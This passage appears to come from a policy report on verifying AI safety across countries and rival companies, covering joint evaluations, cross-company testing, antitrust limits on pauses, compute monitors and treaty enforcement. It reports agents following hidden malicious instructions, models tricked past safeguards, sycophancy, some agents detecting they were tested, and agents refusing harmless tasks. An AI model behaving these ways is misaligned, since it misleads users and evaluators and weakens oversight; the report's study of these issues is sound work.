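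In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of primary-school maths problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that Singapore first measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, while the United States measured 96.4. The testers compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Britain's was 94.8, so a 95 per cent threshold would still have produced different verdicts in Britain and the United States.

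The scores differed more on a reading test. The Americans spent more time improving their instructions to the model and told it to reason step by step. They measured 82.7, against 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a tester who made less effort would make the model look safer than it is, so a certificate should state how hard the testers tried.

For the next exercise, testers from nine members examined whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, refused harmful requests equally well in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests and native speakers judged the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The requests concerned crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. On average, the speakers found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable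 and 74 per cent of the other's, and results were slightly worse outside English.

The institutes also used another AI model to judge the answers. Its judgements differed from those of the human judges in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, often because an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. People also disagreed for legal reasons. One request was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian testers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. Two countries can therefore agree on what a model did but disagree on whether it broke a rule.

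### Testing agents is harder

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Two models were each given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks asked directly for fraud. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to hidden malicious instructions, or could lead it to leak private information. The agents acted acceptably in only about 46 and 23 per cent of cases. Those figures understate how safe the agents were, because some failures were technical and refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure.

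Judging the results was harder than in a question-and-answer test. The two AI judges' verdicts differed from people's in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and language. Human judges were sometimes unsure, for example about whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents detected that the situation was simulated, which might have changed how they behaved.

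British, European and Australian testers also gave two models hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. In one set of 79 exercises, one model had a mix of successes and failures on 49 per cent of the exercises, and the other on 57 per cent. Testers who ran each exercise only once could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacked an ability. The results became steadier over the first five attempts and changed little after that, so five looks like a sensible minimum for routine tests. Tests for catastrophic abilities should probably use more, since one success may be enough to do harm.

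The network has started to turn these lessons into a common standard. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, match settings and scoring, get the best performance from a model and keep records. However, the guidance has no pass mark, and no accreditation body backs it.

The exercises were also easier than a real audit between rivals because the testers cooperated openly and mostly used public test questions and models whose weights anyone can download. In a weapons test, the questions themselves may be secret. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold such dangerous details. That is sensible, but a foreign government could then no longer trace the cause of a difference in scores the way the testers did in 2024.

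### Where does China stand?

China does not belong to the network, and the United States has an ambivalent role in it. American testers helped lead the 2024 exercise, but the United States was the only current member absent from the next two. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said its AI centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. China would have little reason to accept the network's certificates without a say in its standards.

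China is meanwhile building up its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had grown to 38 members by August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, reports that one of the organisation's main functions is to harmonise technical standards. If the organisation and the Western network develop separate tests, a certificate from one may mean little to the other.

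American and Chinese testers could start with a model that both can already download, such as one of DeepSeek's. Each side could run the same harmless tests on the same file, then exchange code and look for the causes of any differences in their scores. They would learn whether their measurements agree without having to reveal secrets or accept each other's rules.

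## Can rival companies check one another?

Rival AI companies can test each other's released models without waiting for a treaty, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025. Companies can also warn each other of dangers and make similar safety promises. But these measures reveal little about what a competitor is building in private, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

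### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The testers sent their questions over the internet and never had the models' weights. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have interfered with the tests. The models could still refuse requests because they had learned to do so in training.

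OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into giving forbidden answers. On factual questions designed to provoke mistakes, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more errors.

Anthropic tested the models mostly in simulated situations. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed with users too readily. Anthropic published results in which a competitor's model did better than its own, which suggests that rivalry did not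 dictate its findings.

OpenAI warned against treating the scores as an exact comparison, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. The exchange also covered only released models, not internal ones. It gave no way to check whether either company had published all its results.

The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to a deal on further tests.

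### Sharing warnings without sharing models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, if Anthropic finds a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, it can send the wording to OpenAI, which can check the warning by testing its own models. But no outside body seems to check whether members pass on everything they should.

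The forum has struggled to address model copying, or "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. One company might see only a few suspicious accounts, so the companies would need to share what they see to spot a campaign. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of competition law, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

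Copying also makes cross-testing between American and Chinese companies difficult, because testers and copiers both want to ask a model many questions with its filters relaxed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, and a thorough safety evaluation could generate as many. Some American companies are suspicious of each other too. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of use, though it said OpenAI could still run safety tests. An independent laboratory could test both companies' models and give each company only the other's scores.

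### What have Chinese companies promised?

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect their data and be more open about their work. The commitments resemble the Seoul pledge but do not require a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop. An industry alliance with links to the government organised the commitments and does not appear to have published results for each company.

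The Chinese government has more control over public chatbots, which developers must register before release. But the registration tests have mostly checked what a chatbot says, such as whether it gives politically forbidden or discriminatory answers. A model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon, so a foreign rival would learn little from a successful registration.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

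Several companies have made their safety promises conditional on what their rivals do. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, and to make any relaxation public. Google DeepMind has warned that it may not follow its framework fully unless others adopt similar ones. These clauses protect a careful company from being undercut, but they also allow the least careful developer to cause everyone else to lower their standards.

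A company could instead promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. OpenAI made a promise of this general kind in its 2018 charter. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. But OpenAI would decide whether the condition had been met.

Promises of this kind need reliable evidence about rivals, because a false alarm can end a pause that everyone is honouring. Suppose several companies pause, and each will resume if it thinks another has cheated. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that one of them wrongly concludes another has cheated, the pause has only a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of lasting a year, even if nobody cheats. The companies could improve the odds by agreeing to investigate before anyone resumes.

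In September 2026 Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Outsiders have no agreed way to check whether it has. A company could release fewer models while training new ones just as fast.

### Why is an agreed pause legally risky?

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint pause is such an agreement. Felstead (2025) identifies limiting output, dividing up a market and exchanging information as the main concerns under American law. The legal risk varies greatly with what the companies do.

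| What the companies do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause alone, without any understanding with rivals | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Publish test methods and results | Low | Anyone can use them, including new competitors |
| Warn each other about a particular flaw or attack | Usually low | The warning need not reveal business plans |
| Adopt a common safety standard | Moderate | It may shut out smaller companies |
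| Exchange release dates, costs or training plans | High | It helps rivals coordinate |
| Agree to delay a model or pause training | Highest | The agreement itself limits competition |

American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security warns that a coordinated delay might be treated as automatically illegal, and that public safety is a weak defence even when courts do weigh harms and benefits. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

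A company that loses a private antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced AI systems, and Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed it. Six days later, the first such case over an AI slowdown accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of a pact to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a pact, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that such a recent pact had already harmed customers. But the case gives company lawyers another reason to be cautious.

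European law is at least as awkward for a pause. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development". It allows an exception if an agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would have a better purpose, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to hold back a technology.

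The Commission has general guidelines on joint research, standards and information exchange, but does not appear to have issued any on AI safety agreements. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that EU regulators would be sceptical of an exemption.

To check that a rival has paused, a company would want the rival's chip records and training plans, which are among the legally riskiest things for competitors to exchange. An independent inspector could examine them and report only whether each company had kept the agreement. The companies would then not have to share secrets with each other, but their agreement to pause could still be illegal.

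### Would guidance or an exemption help?

In December 2024, American officials withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for views on new ones in February 2026 (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026), but no replacement appears to have followed. A company can ask either agency for its opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months, which is too slow for a newly discovered flaw.

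Companies and lawyers disagree about how much cooperation on safety antitrust law prevents. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room than the debate suggests. Lehane and Miller are probably right about tests and warnings, but a joint slowdown is much harder to defend.

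In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would let companies share information about listed dangers, including weapons, loss of control and secret development by China that tries to evade verification. Companies could also agree to delay training or release if they first told the Justice Department in writing which danger they were addressing and what they would restrict. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was essentially their only purpose.

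The bill would make it easier for companies to agree on a pause, but it would not help anyone check that they were keeping to it. Companies would have to give notice but would not need approval, and nobody would have to confirm that they had stopped. The notice would also be secret, so a foreign government could not use it as evidence of American restraint.

Congress does not appear to have passed the exemption, although its supporters had secured a place for it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Trump administration has since dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request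 a ruse.

That suspicion is reasonable, since a pause could protect the leading companies' position while they kept selling their existing models. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. Guidance could settle many doubts about sharing warnings, but as Just Security points out, it would not stop private lawsuits or state-law claims. Companies that want a pause would be safer asking a government to order one.

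### Can companies build methods that governments later adopt?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set rules for outside testing before release, incident reporting and auditor certification. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planners have not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Governments still lack a common standard for dangerous models and a way to accredit testers. If the authority works, they could save years by taking it over.

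The three companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. A government agency supervises FINRA, and most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it. But the AI companies plan to start without government oversight and have not said how they would punish a violation. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the new body will make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

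American nuclear companies are a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute whose teams, including staff from other companies, inspect every nuclear power plant. Poor ratings can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies knew that one more accident could turn the public against all of them. But most of them served separate regions, so they risked little by showing each other their methods. They also answered to a government regulator that could shut a plant down.

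Self-regulation without penalties has a worse record. The American chemical industry began a safety programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had been reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members that broke its rules.

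Unlike an auditor that the company pays, a competitor gains from finding a fault. But two companies that test each other can retaliate, and both may prefer to avoid a scandal that would bring stricter regulation. Cross-testing is therefore a good way to improve tests and find flaws in released models, but for evidence that a company has kept to a limit, governments would need inspectors who do not depend on the industry's goodwill.

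## What should follow when a check finds a breach or gives no clear answer?

Officials should respond to an alarm by asking questions first, and impose penalties only after other evidence confirms it, because a large monitoring system could produce far more false alarms than real ones. But they have to ask quickly, since a violator could finish training a forbidden model while officials are still discussing the alarm.

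### How many alarms would be false?

Kimpson's monitor, which checks the electrical current a chip draws for signs of undeclared work, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If monitors on 100,000 chips raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each would require about 1,900 inspectors on duty at all times.

This assumes that every chip behaves like the one Kimpson tested, and a single alarm is a poor basis for a rate. By his estimate, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 false alarms an hour for an idle chip and 6.3 for one generating answers. Across 100,000 chips, that would mean 60,000 false alarms an hour if all were idle, or 630,000 if all were generating answers. The true rate could also be much lower than one in 8.8 hours.

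Inspectors can filter out most false alarms by looking at many chips together, because a large training run sets off the alarms on all its chips at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. Inspectors could respond only when at least 100 were in alarm together, which would almost never happen by chance. They would miss a hidden run on fewer than about 70 chips, but such a run would need over a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest limit discussed earlier. The method fails if false alarms have a common cause, such as a software update, which could change the current in thousands of chips on the same afternoon.

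Another option is to make each monitor less sensitive. Kimpson tried several such settings, and the monitor still caught all 188 hidden training episodes. But the best-disguised training in his other recordings scored only slightly above the alarm threshold. When he added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed that disguised run completely. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms, so it would have looked better to inspectors. Tests with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still caught ordinary training.

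*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* instead combines evidence over time, using simulated readings from a meter for a whole building. For each five-minute period, the program calculates p, the share of periods of permitted work that look at least as much like training as that period does. It converts p into a weight, 1/(2√p), multiplies the weights together as the day goes on, and raises an alarm once the product passes 1,000. A period with a p of 0.25 has a weight of 1 and leaves the product unchanged, while one with a p of 0.01 has a weight of 5. Five periods in a row with a weight of 5 bring the product to 3,125, which is enough to raise the alarm.

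In theory, this limits false alarms to about one per 1,000 buildings, however long the monitoring lasts. If the program instead raised an alarm whenever a period's p-value fell below 0.01, it would produce about 2,880 false alarms a day across 1,000 buildings.

The drawbacks are delay and some missed breaches. The program caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day when they used the best disguise in the study, which varies how much work each training step does. It would have missed nearly all the others however long it monitored them. But in a small experiment, this disguise almost doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

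Suppose one of 1,000 monitored buildings contains such a run. Within a day, the program has an 87 per cent chance of flagging that building, and on average it will also flag one building that is not in breach. An alert is therefore slightly more likely to be false than true. Inspectors could follow up by re-running the declared work. If 90 per cent of real breaches and 5 per cent of false alarms failed that second check, a building that failed both checks would be about 94 per cent likely to be in breach. But if inspectors acted only on buildings that failed both, they would catch 78 per cent of breaches instead of 87.

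### From a query to withdrawal

The response can become more severe as the evidence improves. One possible ladder has six steps.

| Step | When it fits | Who could decide | How the inspected party could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | An unexplained alert | Inspectors | Explain the cause and supply records |
| Repeat test | The explanation does not fit the data | Inspectors | Ask for a second team |
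| Inspection | The repeat test fails, or a credible tip arrives | A joint commission in which the suspect has no veto | Offer another way to show the same thing |
| Suspension of the activity | A breach is likely and may still be going on | The inspectors' chief, for a fixed number of days | Appeal quickly to a technical panel; claim compensation if the suspicion was wrong |
| Loss of chips or market access | Inspectors have established a breach | Member governments | Demand a full hearing and see the evidence |
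| Withdrawal from the agreement | A serious breach continues | Each government for itself | Negotiate during the notice period |

Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps for ambiguous findings. If a query does not settle the matter, inspectors could interview more people at the suspicious site and check more of its work. The inconvenience would give operators a reason to keep good records. Inspectors could then ask for tests that reveal more than a yes or no. The operator's own employees might examine the code first, and foreign inspectors would read it only as a last resort.

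Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for findings that remain doubtful. Without them, a party could build up a serious breach from many small ones, each too uncertain to punish. Partial penalties would sometimes fall on honest parties, so they should be easy to reverse. Extra inspections would be a better choice than confiscating chips.

If the $35 billion data centre described earlier has a useful life of four years, each day of a mistaken suspension wastes about $24 million. A compensation fund would make operators more willing to accept a short suspension, and inspectors more willing to order one.

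Technical findings are the easiest to contest, because the operator can produce its stored records and both sides can repeat the calculation. An accusation based on spying is much harder to answer, since the accuser will rarely reveal its source. Such an accusation should therefore lead to an inspection before any penalty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for several of these steps. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A government would have to acknowledge a query within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council then called a challenge inspection, the government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, foreign officials could watch the site and search anyone who left.

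But the council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it, would work better. The draft is stricter about declared data centres, where the operator must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

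### How fast must the response be?

To stop a forbidden training run, inspectors and governments must detect it and act before it ends. Suppose the run takes 90 days and the response takes 22. The suspected government has five days to explain itself and one day to open the site, as in the draft treaty. The council needs three days to approve an inspection, the inspectors need ten to collect and analyse evidence, and the council needs three more to order a shutdown.

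Inspectors then have to notice the run by day 68. If they notice it on day 30, it stops on day 52. But if the run takes only 40 days, the order to stop comes 12 days after the run ends. By then the operator may have hidden a copy of the weights.

If inspectors are equally likely to notice the run on any given day, and take 60 days on average, they have a 68 per cent chance of acting in time against the 90-day run and a 26 per cent chance against the 40-day run. The second figure is barely above the 25 per cent needed for deterrence in the earlier worked example. Temporarily suspending the 40-day run as soon as the five days for an explanation had passed would raise the chance to 44 per cent. Inspectors should therefore be able to suspend a suspicious activity before they inspect the site.

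The deadlines would also need to shorten over time. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, the 90-day run would take less than 23 days after two years, leaving inspectors almost no time to notice it.

A response that comes after training has finished can still deter a violator that would need more time to benefit from the model. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that a country which built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) would not automatically dominate others. It would first have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might take longer than training. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from training dangerous models rather than rely on such a delay, partly because controlling how people use a finished model would require more intrusive checks.

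They also considered destroying existing chips and dismantling the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. But everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI, so they chose to monitor the chips instead.

### Force under a treaty

If the council finds a breach, the draft treaty lets it demand closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review its actions afterwards.

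The main objection is that the attacker judges the evidence and the review comes too late. In 2003, a treaty like this could have strengthened the American case for going to war over Iraq's supposed weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself against what it sees as a mortal threat, and that written conditions at least limit abuse. The conditions might restrain a government that cares about its reputation, but they would do little to help a country that had already been bombed by mistake.

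Force can also end the inspections it is meant to support. United Nations inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA within two weeks.

Withdrawal is a weak response to a breach under the draft treaty, because a country must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters before it leaves. These conditions stop a violator from leaving to race legally, but they also stop the injured country from resuming the race. The treaty would therefore lose the simplest deterrent and depend more on sanctions and force.

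### Remote shutdown and trade penalties

Four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include switches that could disable chips. A hacker or a hostile government could abuse these switches, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve their use. Suppose there are five keyholders, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of stealing each key. The attacker has a 41 per cent chance of being able to shut down the chips if one key is enough, but less than a 1 per cent chance if three are needed.

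Requiring more approvals also makes justified shutdowns harder. If each keyholder independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving one, at least three of the five would agree 94 per cent of the time, but all five would agree only 33 per cent of the time. A rule that gave both the United States and China a veto would let each block a shutdown over its own violations. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a simpler last resort, cutting the power to a whole monitored data centre. This would not require a switch in every chip, but the host government could send its own guards to keep the power on.

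Trade penalties carry less risk of war. Scher and colleagues would let members buy AI chips and deny them to outsiders. If a violator and its rival started with equal computing power, and the rival's grew 2.5-fold in a year while the violator got no new chips, the violator would end the year with 40 per cent of the rival's computing power. This is too slow to stop a 90-day training run, though supporters can reply that a government deciding whether to cheat will also consider what happens after the run. Denying chips works better against countries that depend on imports than between the United States and China, which already restrict this trade and could both make chips at home.

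### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect powerful states to sabotage a rival's project before it produces superintelligence. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think the threat could discourage such projects even without a treaty. Their argument depends on how much states fear losing the race. According to Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, one of its premises is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.

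Sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. Some people already want to prepare for the most violent option, and *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on one such proposal, aimed at Chinese data centres.

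Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that the threat may not deter. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that ignoring milder sabotage would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. This answers the objection only in part, because the threat deters reliably only if the response harms the violator more than losing the project would, and a more harmful response is also more likely to start a war.

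*Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, the milder options would disappear, leaving only missile attacks and a dangerously unstable standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an uncontrolled race carries the same danger, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They propose that states say in advance what might provoke sabotage, above all a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, doubts that the appearance of such a fleet would give states enough warning, because the systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts this would take months or years.

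Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can stop a project whether or not the victim identifies the attacker. But uncertainty about the attacker could still cause a war. Large training runs often break down without sabotage, so a government expecting attacks might easily blame a rival for a broken chip.

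False alarms would be especially dangerous under this arrangement. In the 1,000-building example, a state that attacked at the first alert would hit an innocent site slightly more often than a guilty one. The follow-up check would make the evidence much stronger, but the suspected country would have to open its records, which it is unlikely to do for a rival that may be choosing targets.
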